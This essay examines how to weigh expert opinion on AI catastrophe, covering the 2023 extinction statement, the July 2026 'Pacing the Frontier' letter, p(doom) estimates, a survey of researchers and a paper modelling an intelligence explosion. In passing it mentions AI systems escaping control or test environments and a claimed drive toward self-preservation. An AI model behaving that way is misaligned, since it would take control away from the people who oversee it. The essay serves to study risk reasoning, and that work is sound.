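# How much weight expert opinion about AI risk deserves, and how it should be reported

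## What experts say about AI risk, and in what form

Expert opinion about AI risk consists of the judgements that researchers, engineers and others with relevant training make about how likely advanced artificial intelligence is to cause serious harm, how soon, and by what means. The harms in dispute range from cyberattacks and engineered pathogens to people losing control of AI systems, with human extinction as the extreme case. No such catastrophe has happened, so there is no past frequency from which to estimate the risk, as there is for house fires. Governments, journalists and voters therefore rely heavily on experts, who disagree widely. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the probability of an AI-caused existential catastrophe at 99%, while Yann LeCun thinks it is effectively zero (Field, 2025, *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*).

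Experts give their opinions about AI risk in signed statements, single probabilities quoted in news stories, survey answers, panel forecasts, and papers that make arguments. The form greatly affects how much an outsider learns about the reasons for an opinion and what they can do with it.

### Signed statements

The best-known signed statement is a single sentence that the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published on 30 May 2023. Its signatories agreed that mitigating "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. According to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), they included the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as well as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour.

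The organisers kept the statement short on purpose. Its preamble, reported in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), explained that people find it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks and that a succinct text might help. In *Statement on AI Extinction*, an announcement on the forum LessWrong, the organisers hoped to widen the range of views that people can respectably discuss. Listing reasons would have made this harder, since every added reason gives somebody grounds not to sign. *Read This Terrifying One-Sentence Statement About AI's Threat to Humanity* (Bova, 2023) reported that the Center's director, Dan Hendrycks, instead set out several routes to disaster, including bioweapons, in an email to a news outlet. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 1% could sign the statement as comfortably as one who puts it at 50%. Someone who reads only the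 statement therefore learns who thinks the matter deserves attention, but not how probable any signatory thinks extinction is, or when or how they think it would happen.

Short statements have stayed popular. In 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, called for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. The newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, reported that over 50,000 people had signed the call.

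The July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" is somewhat more informative. Its signatories work at the companies that build the most capable AI systems, and they want the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The full text, which the newsletter writer thezvi reproduced in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, sketches an argument. AI companies think they could be close to automating AI research, which might push capabilities past the point where people can understand or control the systems. Competition stops any one company or country from slowing down alone, and the means to slow down together don't exist yet. The letter offers no evidence for any of these steps, but a sceptic can at least see which claims to challenge.

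The signature list also needs some care. akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, an online copy of the list from 28 July, counted 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. The list includes chief scientists near the top and a recruiter and an account executive further down. According to a tally from the same day, quoted by thezvi, signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn. The letter was hardly a revolt of staff against their employers. Both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, claimed to have helped with the wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

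thezvi, who admired the letter, thought its drafters had deliberately kept the wording broad and left out the full scale of the danger so that people could sign without endorsing a particular view of it. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned of extinction, complained about this omission. He suspected the public would take "emerging risks" to mean models that break out of their test environments, while signatories had in mind machines that displace humanity.

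Some signatories held quite different opinions about the risk, which their comments show but the signature list does not. Seventy signatories, about 6% of the list that akrolsmir copied, left comments. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace of development was dangerous yet, but wanted the option to slow down if it became so. David Clyde of OpenAI feared every path he could see that lacked a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Nate Kratzer of Meta thought good outcomes were the most likely.

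### Probabilities, surveys and panels

Researchers and journalists use p(doom) as an informal name for a person's probability that AI causes a catastrophe. In September 2026, Axios's *Here's how AI could kill us all* collected several estimates: 99.99% from Yampolskiy, around 20% from Elon Musk, between 10% and 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and 10% to 20% from Hinton. These figures are less precise than they seem, and they aren't all comparable, because some speakers mean extinction by "doom" and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control. Hinton himself told CNN, "Anybody who estimates probabilities like that is really just making a wild guess," and called the results gut feeling. An estimate of this kind shows how strongly someone believes a catastrophe will happen, but not where that belief came from.

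Many warnings give no probability. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had long expected AI to advance fairly gradually and turn out safe, now sees "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. The shift is informative given his earlier views, but "meaningful" could mean 2% or 40%.

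Surveys and panels are more systematic than quotations in the press. They are forms of elicitation, which means obtaining experts' judgements by a set procedure, such as a survey, a panel or a structured interview. Readers can learn whom the organiser asked, how the questions were worded and how many people answered, which a press quotation leaves out. Field, for instance, emailed 1,090 people and got 111 responses, a rate of about 10%. Respondents rated their agreement with nine statements, including that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, on a five-point scale that didn't record their reasons.

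In 2022 Vael Gates interviewed around 100 AI researchers and had them explain their views on the risk. Field took 42 of those conversations, used a language model to extract the main objections to worrying about AI, and reworded the top nine as the survey's statements. That is a sensible way to write a questionnaire, but the resulting percentages leave out people's reasons, so a reader can't tell whether two people who disagreed with a statement had the same objection to it.

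A forecasting panel puts probabilities on a fixed list of questions, often over several rounds with discussion in between. Some organisers also collect rationales, the written reasons an expert gives for a judgement. Later reports tend to repeat only the median or a headline. For example, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a 2026 paper, lists in its references a November 2026 update from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, whose title includes "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". A reader who knows the update only from this paper learns the predicted date but not any reasoning the update gives for it.

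### A paper that shows its working

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) takes up the worry behind the July letter at much greater length. It asks whether automating AI research could compress years of AI progress into months or less. Its 22 authors include Hinton and Bengio, who had signed the 2023 sentence, as well as OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, who had both signed the July letter.

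They describe a feedback loop in which AI systems that get better at AI research add to the research workforce, and the larger workforce builds better systems, which enlarge it again. They then identify four frictions that could slow this loop: research gets harder as the easy discoveries run out, experiments need computing power and training needs data, some tasks may be hard to automate, and some processes, such as long training runs, take time. They review the evidence on each, calling the evidence on computing power mixed and acknowledging that they lack direct evidence on how much slow processes would delay progress.

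They analyse the first friction with a calculation in which λ is how strongly research output responds to more research labour, and β is how quickly further gains become harder to find as software improves. If AI does all the research, the labour supply grows in proportion to software quality, and the growth rate of software quality is then proportional to that quality raised to the power λ − β. Progress therefore speeds up if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1 and peters out if it is below 1.

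Averaging estimates from an earlier study of three subfields of AI gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. With these values, each doubling of software quality takes about 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start.

Chan and colleagues also publish enough detail for a critic to rework their result, which a signature on a statement does not allow. Their central estimates of r for the three subfields lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but the 90% credible intervals (the ranges that should contain the true value with 90% probability) are wide, and two of the three extend below 1, where no explosion happens. The data come from years in which computing power was growing fast, so some of the gains attributed to better software may be due to bigger computers. That would make the estimates of r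 too high. A reader who finds this persuasive can lower λ to 1.2, keep everything else the same and find that the tenfold speed-up takes about 33 months instead of 17.

The paper argues some points better than others. Its figures for how much research AI already does inside the companies come largely from those companies, and outsiders can't check most of these figures. It supports the step from very fast progress to catastrophe with a few paragraphs, some references and one worrying incident, but no calculation. A reader could accept the whole analysis of r and still be unsure how likely extinction is.

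Press coverage also left out much of the working. In *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself*, Olson (2026) listed the prominent authors, described the scenario of a year's advances in weeks, and fairly reported that the authors consider the outcome far from certain. Olson also named the main frictions, but left out r and its intervals, and in one sentence changed the paper's "could" to "will".

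### Bare and reasoned opinion

A bare opinion is an expert's conclusion stated without evidence or reasoning. A reasoned opinion includes the evidence, assumptions and steps behind the conclusion, so that others can check it. The 2023 sentence is a clear example of a bare opinion, and the analysis of r is a good example of a reasoned one.

Most opinions fall somewhere between bare and thoroughly reasoned. The July letter sets out steps in an argument but gives no evidence for them. In its comments, Patryk Grzelak of Anthropic says only that technology shouldn't require a leap of faith for human survival. Alex Cloud, also of Anthropic, reports that a year earlier he wrote his own code and that he now gives Claude, the company's AI model, high-level instructions while it runs his experiments. This is evidence from only one person, but others can compare it with their own experience. Joe Carlsmith,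 another Anthropic employee, left only a link to an essay. Readers who don't follow the link see a bare opinion, though the essay may give thorough reasons for it. Whether an opinion is bare therefore depends on what a particular audience sees, and an expert who offers a bare opinion may have excellent reasons that he or she hasn't given.

### Evidence, strength and decisions

Arguments about expert opinion often confuse three questions: whether an opinion is evidence, how strong that evidence is, and what a decision should be based on. The example of a used car helps separate them.

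Suppose a buyer thinks there is a one in five chance that a car's gearbox is failing, which is odds of 1 to 4. A mechanic drives it round the block and pronounces the gearbox bad, with no explanation. Suppose also that this mechanic condemns 80% of the gearboxes that really are failing and 10% of the sound ones. The likelihood ratio is how probable a piece of evidence is if a claim is true, divided by how probable it is if the claim is false. Here it is 80% divided by 10%, or 8. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, has a simple form when one works in odds:

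new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The verdict came with no reasons, but it still raises the odds that the gearbox is failing from 1 to 4 up to 8 to 4, or 2 to 1. The buyer should now think a failing gearbox about 67% likely, up from 20%.

The evidential weight of an expert's view is how far learning of it should change someone else's belief. The likelihood ratio measures this by comparing how likely the expert would be to hold the view if it were true with how likely if it were false. Suppose a buyer thinks a car has a 20% chance of a faulty gearbox, and a mechanic who is short of work condemns 80% of faulty gearboxes and 40% of sound ones. The ratio is 2, so if he condemns this gearbox, the probability that it is faulty rises only to one in three. A mechanic who condemns every car has a ratio of 1, so the buyer can ignore him, however experienced he is.

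Deciding what to do is a separate matter. If a new gearbox costs £2,000 and a proper inspection £100, even the one in three chance given by the mechanic who wants the work justifies paying for the inspection before buying. Weak evidence can justify a cheap precaution, but it would be a poor reason to scrap the car.

The same method can be applied to the July letter, although nobody has the track record needed to estimate the percentages. One would need to know how probable it is that more than 1,200 employees would sign if AI is likely to end in catastrophe, and how probable it is if AI isn't. Because the wording suited both Hadfield and Clyde, many employees would probably have signed either way, so the likelihood ratio for "catastrophe is likely" must be closer to 1 than one would assume from the number of signatures. The letter is excellent evidence for the more modest claim that many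 people inside the AI companies want a way to slow down.

Here too, a probability does not by itself determine a decision. Soares, in the criticism that thezvi reproduced, described experts as split between a 2–20% chance of AI destroying civilisation and a chance above 90%, and said that officials would close a bridge at once if its engineers disagreed like that. If those numbers are right, the disagreement hardly matters to the decision about the bridge, since even a 2% risk is too high. But closing a bridge does little harm, whereas Chan and colleagues count delayed progress, including in medicine, among the downsides of slowing AI. The letter asks for much less than a halt to AI development. Danny Sawyer, a research scientist at Google, warned that an attempt to pace AI development could do more harm than good, but he signed the letter because he would want any such attempt to be planned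 beforehand.

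## Whether an opinion without reasons is evidence

The car buyer could work out how far to trust the mechanic because the mechanic had judged many gearboxes and somebody had later found out which were failing. No AI researcher has a record like that for catastrophes, so treating a researcher's unexplained alarm as evidence requires some other justification. The usual one is an argument about where experts' beliefs come from.

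### From a belief back to its evidence

Experts have evidence that other people lack, and they would probably believe something else if that evidence were different. Anyone who learns what an expert believes therefore learns something about the evidence, even if the expert never describes it. The philosopher Frank Jackson defended a similar view in 1987, and Weatherson's *Mixing Expert Opinion* (2021) builds on it. On Jackson's view, when a speaker asserts something, the listener gains evidence that the speaker has evidence for it. How the listener should react depends on what the speaker's evidence is likely to be and what the listener could reasonably conclude from it.

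Roche's *Is Evidence of Evidence Evidence?* describes someone who doubts that a departmental meeting is at 3:30, then learns that John, a trusted colleague, is confident that it is. She doesn't know whether John saw an email or asked the organiser, but she should still become more confident herself.

This kind of inference can fail. Fitelson (2011), in *Evidence of evidence is not (necessarily) evidence*, imagines that only John has seen a card drawn from an ordinary pack. Learning that the card is black doubles the probability that John knows it is the ace of spades, from 1 in 52 to 1 in 26, and that knowledge would be conclusive evidence that the card is an ace. Yet the probability that the card is an ace stays at 1 in 13, because learning that it is black rules out the two red aces along with all the other red cards.

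Roche shows that the inference is safe under an extra condition. Once the listener knows whether the other person has good evidence, the hint that pointed to that evidence must not make the claim less likely. Fitelson's hint breaks this condition because, with the ace of spades excluded, 3 of the 51 remaining cards are aces, but only 1 of the 25 remaining black cards is. John's confidence about the meeting meets the condition because it has no effect on the meeting itself.

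Public warnings about AI can persuade companies or governments to take precautions that make a catastrophe less likely. An expert's alarm is therefore better evidence that AI would cause a catastrophe without further precautions than that it will cause one.

### What AI researchers have seen

People who build AI systems have evidence that outsiders lack. They use models before release, see the results of unpublished tests, and notice how much of their own work the models have taken over, as Alex Cloud did in his comment on the July letter. Much of this is evidence about what AI systems can do now and how quickly they are improving. None of it is an observation of a catastrophe, so an expert who predicts one needs further claims, for instance that much more capable systems would escape human control and that people wouldn't notice in time. Many of the arguments for these claims are public.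 An expert whose alarm rests on public arguments may be better at judging them, but has no evidence that a diligent outsider couldn't read.

It is harder to show that experts' beliefs about catastrophe respond to the evidence. A weather forecaster who predicts rain finds out the next day whether it rained, but a researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 20%, or at zero, gets no such correction. Temperament or the opinions of colleagues could keep either belief in place for years. People who already fear a catastrophe also have a reason to go into AI safety, so some researchers in the field may have been alarmed long before they saw anything at work.

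A change of mind is a better sign that an expert is responding to evidence. Paul Christiano worked on AI safety for years while expecting AI to advance fairly gradually, so temperament alone is a poor explanation of why he now sees a "meaningful risk" of losing control in the very near term. Seidel (2014), in *Throwing The Baby Out With The Water*, gives a related example from Chinese football. Guangzhou Evergrande had bought expensive players and Henan Construction mostly hadn't, so anyone who knew this would have expected Guangzhou to win. If the coach of the Chinese national team predicted a Henan win, Seidel thinks it would be rational to infer that he had decisive extra information. The inference works because the coach is presumably good at predicting football, which one could check. A surprising opinion about AI catastrophe might come from decisive information or might be a mistake.

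The argument therefore gives some support to treating opinions about AI as evidence even when they come without reasons. That support is fairly strong for opinions about what systems can do now, weaker for how fast they will improve, and weakest for whether the result will be a catastrophe.

### One expert in numbers

Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI poses a real danger of catastrophe. An expert would voice alarm with probability 0.6 if the danger is real and 0.3 if it isn't. The expert voices alarm but gives no reasons.

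In 1,000 situations like this one, the danger would be real in 100, and the expert would voice alarm in 60 of those. The expert would also voice alarm in 270 of the 900 situations without real danger. Of the 330 alarms, 60 would be correct, so an alarm should raise the listener's probability from 10% to about 18%. Calculating with odds gives the same answer, because the likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.3, or 2, which raises the odds from 1:9 to 2:9.

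Now suppose the expert is more easily alarmed, and would voice alarm with probability 0.5 even if there were no real danger. False alarms increase from 270 to 450, the ratio falls to 1.2, and the listener's probability rises only to about 12%. The same verdict is now weaker evidence, as it was with the mechanic who was short of work.

An expert's calm is also evidence. With the original figures, the expert isn't alarmed in 40 of the 100 dangerous situations and 630 of the 900 safe ones, so the listener should lower their estimate of the danger from 10% to about 6%. Someone who takes alarmed experts seriously but ignores calm ones will end up too worried.

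How the listener came to hear the opinion also matters. Suppose a television producer phones as many as ten experts, one after another, and puts the first alarmed one on the air. Even if there is no danger and each expert has only a 0.3 chance of being alarmed, the producer will find an alarmed one about 97% of the time, provided the experts form their opinions independently. If the danger is real, the producer will almost certainly find one. A viewer who knows only that the programme found an alarmed expert should therefore barely raise their estimate of the probability of danger from 10%.

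The probabilities of 0.6 and 0.3 also depend on what the listener already knows. Suppose the expert's alarm comes entirely from a published test result that the listener has already taken into account. Given that result, the expert would be about equally likely to voice alarm whether or not the danger was real. The ratio of the two probabilities is then close to 1, and the alarm should hardly change the listener's mind.

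### When the listener has heard the argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, generalized this last case in his 2007 essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*. He imagines a famous geologist and a delinquent fourteen-year-old who each make a surprising claim about rocks. A listener, Arthur, reasonably believes the geologist and not the boy. But suppose both then present full technical arguments that are equally good, with references that check out. If Arthur can follow the arguments, the geologist's fame should now make little difference to him.

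If two people both turn out to be physicists, but one has a good argument and the other a bad one, Arthur should still strongly prefer the claim with the good argument. He can learn a lot from an expert's argument even when he already knows the expert's credentials, but the credentials add little once he fully knows the argument.

Yudkowsky explains the difference with a garden sprinkler. When the sprinkler is running, there is a 90% chance that the pavement is slippery. The sprinkler runs for 10% of the night, so someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance of a slippery pavement at 9%. Someone who can see that the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and finding out that it is also night changes nothing, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. One fact screens off another when, once you know the first, learning the second gives you no more evidence about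 the claim.

Expert opinion has the same structure in his account. If a claim is true, there tend to be good arguments for it, and experts who meet these arguments tend to believe it. The chain runs from the truth to the argument and from the argument to the expert's belief. A listener who knows only the belief can reason backwards along the chain. One who knows the argument already has the middle link, so

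P(truth | argument, expert's belief) = P(truth | argument)

A listener may count the same evidence twice if an expert's opinion rests on reasons she has already considered. Suppose she reads the analysis by Chan and colleagues of whether automated research would speed itself up, and raises her probability of danger from 10% to 18%. The next day, one of its authors says on the radio that he is alarmed. If she treats his alarm as new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2, her odds rise from about 2:9 to 4:9, a probability of about 31%. But if his alarm comes from the analysis she has already read, she should stay at 18%.

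Yudkowsky doesn't think anyone can do without authority completely. A leading expert is more likely to know of any counter-evidence, and a listener can't make up for this by studying only the evidence the speaker mentions. Judging a single step in an argument may also take intuition that comes from decades of experience. He accepts that, other things being equal, a claim about probability theory deserves slightly more belief when it comes from the physicist E. T. Jaynes than when it comes from him, but he expects that a good argument can easily outweigh this advantage.

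An expert's opinion, even without reasons, can also be evidence that a listener has misjudged an argument. Christensen's *Formulating Independence* describes two friends who split a restaurant bill in their heads and get different answers. Both have seen the bill, and they have been equally good at this in the past. Each should become less confident, because the disagreement is a sign that he or she may have miscalculated. Similarly, a lay reader might find the analysis of r convincing and then learn that an economist who knows it well does not. Even if the economist has no evidence that the reader lacks, her opinion gives him a reason to doubt his own assessment.

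### What stated arguments leave out

The economist Robin Hanson replied in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay that the conditions for screening off are rare. He thought that only a few technical areas have anything like a full case made to a sizeable group of people who understand all of it. Even where people seem to be making such a case, he wrote, the arguments they present are "often only a small fraction of what convinced someone".

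If Hanson is right, an expert's belief can be evidence beyond the arguments she gives for it. Suppose a researcher publishes two reasons for alarm but was also moved by hundreds of small observations that she never wrote down. A reader who has already accounted for both reasons should still give her alarm some further weight because of those observations, but not its full weight, which would count the published reasons twice. To judge how much weight to add, the reader would need to know how much of her confidence came from the published reasons, which researchers seldom report.

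An expert who gives no reasons may be relying partly on tacit knowledge, meaning skill or judgement that people can't fully put into words. An engineer who has trained many models might correctly sense that a new one is behaving oddly before she can explain why. But people usually develop this kind of judgement by practising and finding out when they were wrong. Engineers get that feedback about training runs, but nobody gets it about AI catastrophes, so tacit knowledge is a better reason to trust an engineer's hunch about a model than her hunch about extinction. Geoffrey Hinton's p(doom), which he called gut feeling, is a hunch about extinction.

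Specialisation is another reason people pass on conclusions without the reasons for them. Mayo-Wilson (2013), in *Reliability of Testimonial Norms in Scientific Communities*, builds a mathematical model in which each medical researcher tests one pill. Researchers who test the same pill can exchange patient records, but those who test different pills can only ask each other whether a pill works. Mayo-Wilson limits them in this way because scientists often can't follow the methods of a distant field, or don't have time to, and read only summaries of its work. A forecast of AI catastrophe can involve computer science, biology and politics, so even a well-informed expert has probably taken some of it on trust. The reasons that expert gives may include other people's opinions that were given without reasons.

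Yudkowsky accepted Hanson's point, but answered that people usually give authority too much credence when they could partly evaluate the arguments themselves. He wrote that experts also follow the herd, and that errors in mathematics go unnoticed. About 17 years later, another commenter objected that in American politics, people now gave authority too little credence. Popular cranks are often better than experts at explaining themselves, and their audiences wrongly think they can follow the technical arguments. A single flaw can invalidate an argument, and someone who checks only part of it may well miss the flaw.

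Both have a point, because readers can check some parts of an argument but not others. Anyone with a calculator can change λ in the analysis by Chan and colleagues and rework the result. Few readers can tell which value of λ fits the data best, so they need someone who knows the studies behind the estimates. But an expert on this one number is much easier to find and question than an expert on the fate of humanity.

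### Mizrahi's case against expert opinion

All of this assumes that experts' beliefs are reasonably good signs of the truth. Mizrahi (2013) denies this in *Why Arguments from Expert Opinion are Weak Arguments*. He considers arguments that conclude a claim is true just because an expert says so, when nobody has any other reason to believe it. He argues that such an argument is weak unless the expert's opinion makes the claim significantly more likely to be true, and that research on expertise shows it doesn't.

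His main evidence is the psychologist Philip Tetlock's long-term study of predictions by academics, economists, policymakers and journalists, who did only slightly better than chance. He compares relying on such predictions to trusting a watch that shows the right time only 55% of the time. He also cites a hospital where emergency staff correctly diagnosed 95% of heart attacks when they followed a set procedure, but only 75% when they relied on their own judgement.

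Mizrahi also argues that if an expert's claim has no evidence behind it, the lack of evidence is a better reason to reject the claim than the expert's word is to accept it. If the claim does have evidence behind it, the listener can appeal to that evidence directly and "cut the middleman".

In *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias*, Mizrahi later considered whether experts might deserve trust because they are less biased than other people. He found many studies in which they weren't. Estate agents, like students, gave estimates that were skewed towards an initial figure. Professional philosophers judged moral dilemmas differently depending on the order in which they read them.

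Seidel agrees that an unreliable source deserves no trust, but rejects Mizrahi's conclusion about experts in general. He argues that someone who does no better than chance in a field isn't an expert in it, though he admits that a defender of experts could use this argument to explain away any bad result. His other replies are stronger. Besides making risky predictions, experts report established facts, as a professor does in a lecture, and poor predictions don't show that these reports are unreliable. Most of Mizrahi's evidence comes from politics, economics, medicine and psychology, where many factors interact, and physics may well be different. In *Mizrahi and Seidel* (2015), the philosopher Martin Hinton thought that Seidel was arguing at cross-purposes with Mizrahi, and that the debate needed clearer terms.

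Seidel's best replies do little to defend opinions about AI catastrophe. The claim that AI will cause human extinction is a prediction, and it concerns politics and economics as well as computers, so Tetlock's results are a serious warning about p(doom) estimates. The comparison with set procedures matters less, because nobody can test a procedure for predicting AI catastrophes against past cases.

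However, Mizrahi's standard for useful evidence is too strict, because it requires an expert's opinion to make a claim more likely to be true than false. In the example with a ratio of 2, the expert's alarms were wrong more than four times out of five, yet hearing one still nearly doubled the listener's probability of a catastrophe. Even a source that answers yes-or-no questions correctly only 55% of the time has a ratio of 55 to 45, or about 1.2, which raises a probability of 10% to about 12%.

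The comparison with a watch is also misleading. A twelve-hour dial has 720 possible minutes, so a random guess would be right about 0.14% of the time. A watch that is right 55% of the time is right about 400 times as often, so its reading is excellent evidence about the time, even though the watch is too unreliable to use for catching a train.

A listener can bypass the expert and consult the evidence directly only if that evidence is accessible. Mizrahi concedes that when it isn't, the fact that evidence exists can still be a reason to accept the claim. If an expert gives an opinion without reasons, that opinion may be the listener's only sign that evidence exists. Mizrahi's studies give good grounds for keeping the likelihood ratio low in fields like this one, but not for setting it at exactly 1.

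### Updating on evidence nobody has described

Weatherson proposes that a listener who learns an expert's opinion should decide how far to change his own by aiming to respond to the evidence that the expert responded to. In his example, an urn holds 25 white and 25 black marbles. Carmen picks one at random, secretly marks it, and puts it in a jar with nine others from the urn. An expert, Ivy, looks at the jar and reports her probability that the marked marble is white. She can't see the mark, so the marked marble could be any of the ten. If she reports 70%, the listener can infer that she saw seven white marbles and respond to that fact as if he had seen the jar himself.

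Suppose Ivy says only that the marble is probably white. The listener can then infer that the jar holds at least six white marbles, but not whether it holds six or ten. Because he knows how Carmen filled the jar, he can still average over the possible jars, weighting each by how likely it is, and get a probability of about 65% that the marble is white.

Nobody knows the rules of the game for AI catastrophe. A researcher who says 15% might have seen an alarming test of an unreleased model, read the same public arguments as everyone else, or settled on a figure close to her colleagues'. Unlike Ivy's 70%, her number is compatible with very different bodies of evidence, some of which should change the listener's mind much more than others. Her training may also have shaped her estimate, and a listener without that training can't easily tell how.

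The listener can still make a rough adjustment. Suppose he thinks the expert is equally likely to be careful or easily alarmed. If there were no danger, a careful expert would voice alarm with probability 0.1 and an easily alarmed one with probability 0.5, so the average false-alarm rate is 0.3. If the danger were real, either sort would voice alarm with probability 0.6. The listener should therefore again raise his probability of danger from 10% to about 18%.

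But this 18% could change a lot once he learns more about the expert. If he learns that she is careful, the likelihood ratio is 6 and his probability should rise to 40%. If she turns out to be easily alarmed, it should fall to about 12%. Her opinion alone was some evidence, but he couldn't have known how much without learning more about her or her reasons.

The same ignorance makes double counting hard to notice. Someone who has read the paper by Chan and colleagues can see that a second article repeats its calculation, and can discount the article accordingly. But that reader can't tell from a signature on the July letter whether the signatory was persuaded by the same line of argument or by an internal result that no outsider has seen. The first kind of signature should hardly change the reader's view, while the second might reasonably change it a good deal. If a signatory included one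 sentence, such as "I'm relying on the published estimates of how fast AI research could speed up", a reader of the paper would know that the signature added little new evidence.

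## Who is an expert on AI risk, and how their record can be checked

A warning from a careful expert deserves much more weight than one from an expert who is easily alarmed, but listeners often don't know which kind they have heard. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) asks how a layperson could find out such things. He imagines a novice who must choose between two rival experts on a question he can't judge himself.

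A novice may have five sources of evidence about experts: the arguments they give, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials and what people who know the field think of them, their interests and biases, and their track records. Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five, though novices often can't get them.

### Arguments and credentials

Sometimes a novice can check an argument because he has good reason to accept its premises and can see that they support the conclusion. Goldman calls this direct justification. But an expert's argument usually contains many premises whose truth a novice can't judge, even if he understands them. Goldman calls these premises esoteric. One example is the value of λ in the analysis by Chan and colleagues.

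A novice can get indirect justification for believing an expert from how she argues. Suppose she answers all of her rival's evidence, but the rival can't answer hers. The novice can't tell whether her answers are right, but she may well be winning because she knows more, which would make her more likely to be right. Goldman warns that polish and quick replies can come from coaching, so the better debater isn't necessarily the better expert.

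Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, thinks this warning makes the test nearly useless. In disputes over climate change, well-prepared contrarians can sound as good as climate scientists, or better, because they have practised debating. The test has the same weakness in arguments about AI risk, where the two sides often address different claims. For example, a researcher who points out that today's chatbots have no goals of their own hasn't answered a claim about much more capable systems. Written exchanges are a better guide than stage debates because both sides have time to find an answer, and readers can more easily notice when one is missing.

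Credentials are also little help in deciding whose view of AI risk to believe. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the Turing Award for their work on neural networks, the technology behind modern AI. The award is excellent evidence that all three know how to make neural networks learn, but Hinton fears a catastrophe and LeCun doesn't, so it can't be a reason to believe one over the other.

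Goldman treats credentials as a kind of agreement, because the people who award them vouch for the holder's grasp of the field. He also shows that agreement among experts counts for less if some of them simply follow others, so a novice needs to know how the experts reached their opinions as well as how many of them agree.

### Which expertise bears on the question

Goldman separates the main questions of a field from questions about the existing evidence and what prominent researchers make of it. An expert in the full sense knows a great deal about both. An expert in a weaker sense knows the evidence and arguments thoroughly but may turn out to be wrong on the main question. Nobody knows yet whether AI will cause a catastrophe, so nobody can show that they are an expert on it in the full sense, though plenty of people are experts in the weaker sense.

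Different professions are expert on different parts of AI risk. People who build AI systems know most about what the next generation is likely to do. Safety researchers study whether a system might pursue goals its makers didn't intend, and how to detect it. Security specialists know how hard it is to stop an intruder from stealing a model, and economists know how quickly firms adopt new tools. Forecasters may have no special knowledge of AI, but good ones have practice turning scattered evidence into probabilities.

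Levy discusses epistemic trespassing, in which an expert settles a question in someone else's field by his own reading of the evidence. Someone who studies how viruses evolve, for example, usually can't judge whether a lockdown does more good than harm. Outsiders may struggle to tell who is trespassing. One philosopher Levy discusses classes the physicist William Happer as a trespasser for denying that people are causing climate change, but climate science relies on physicists too. AI catastrophe is a harder case because no field covers all of it, so it helps to ask anyone who gives a single probability which parts of the estimate they have taken on trust.

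### Do AI researchers know the arguments?

Field asked his 111 respondents how well they knew eight technical concepts, four from ordinary machine learning and four from AI safety. They answered on a five-step scale from "never heard of it" to "know it well". About two thirds of those who gave their job were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were safety researchers.

Many respondents had either never heard of the safety concepts or had only heard of them. The figure was 33% for the alignment problem, the challenge of getting AI systems to pursue human values reliably, and 58% for scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising systems that are more capable than their supervisors. It was 63% for instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would tend to pursue some of the same subgoals, such as self-preservation. Everybody knew about machine learning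 algorithms, although 41% were equally unfamiliar with Markov random fields, a more specialised topic. (The abstract states that only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, but according to the paper's own results 21% knew it well or fairly well.)

People who knew the safety concepts also tended to be more worried. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that people can always just turn off an AI that behaves badly, compared with 41% of the others. Respondents who knew about instrumental convergence were less inclined to think that people overstate catastrophic risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.23), and familiarity would account for only about 5% of the variation in that opinion.

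Field suggests that much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the research. A computer vision specialist has no more reason to have read about instrumental convergence than a software developer has to know about cybersecurity, so he may be unconcerned because he hasn't come across the arguments. If he would probably be unconcerned whether or not the danger was real, his lack of concern is weak evidence against it.

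But it could equally be that concern leads people to study the subject. Someone who finds the first article on AI safety unconvincing is unlikely to read ten more and learn the vocabulary. Similarly, most people who can explain homeopathic dilutions in detail believe in homeopathy, but that isn't evidence that it works. People can also be familiar with an idea without knowing the term for it. Most respondents didn't know the term "instrumental convergence", but 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI.

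The sample makes the link between knowledge and concern even harder to interpret. Judging by the published percentages, it included only about eight safety researchers, most of them from the Cambridge fellowship programme that funded the survey. They averaged 1.57 on a five-point scale of agreement that people overstate catastrophic risks, while everyone else averaged about 3.3. If they also averaged two points higher than the others on familiarity with instrumental convergence, and answers had a typical spread, those eight people alone could produce a correlation of about −0.19 between familiarity and agreement. Among everyone else, that link might then be close to zero.

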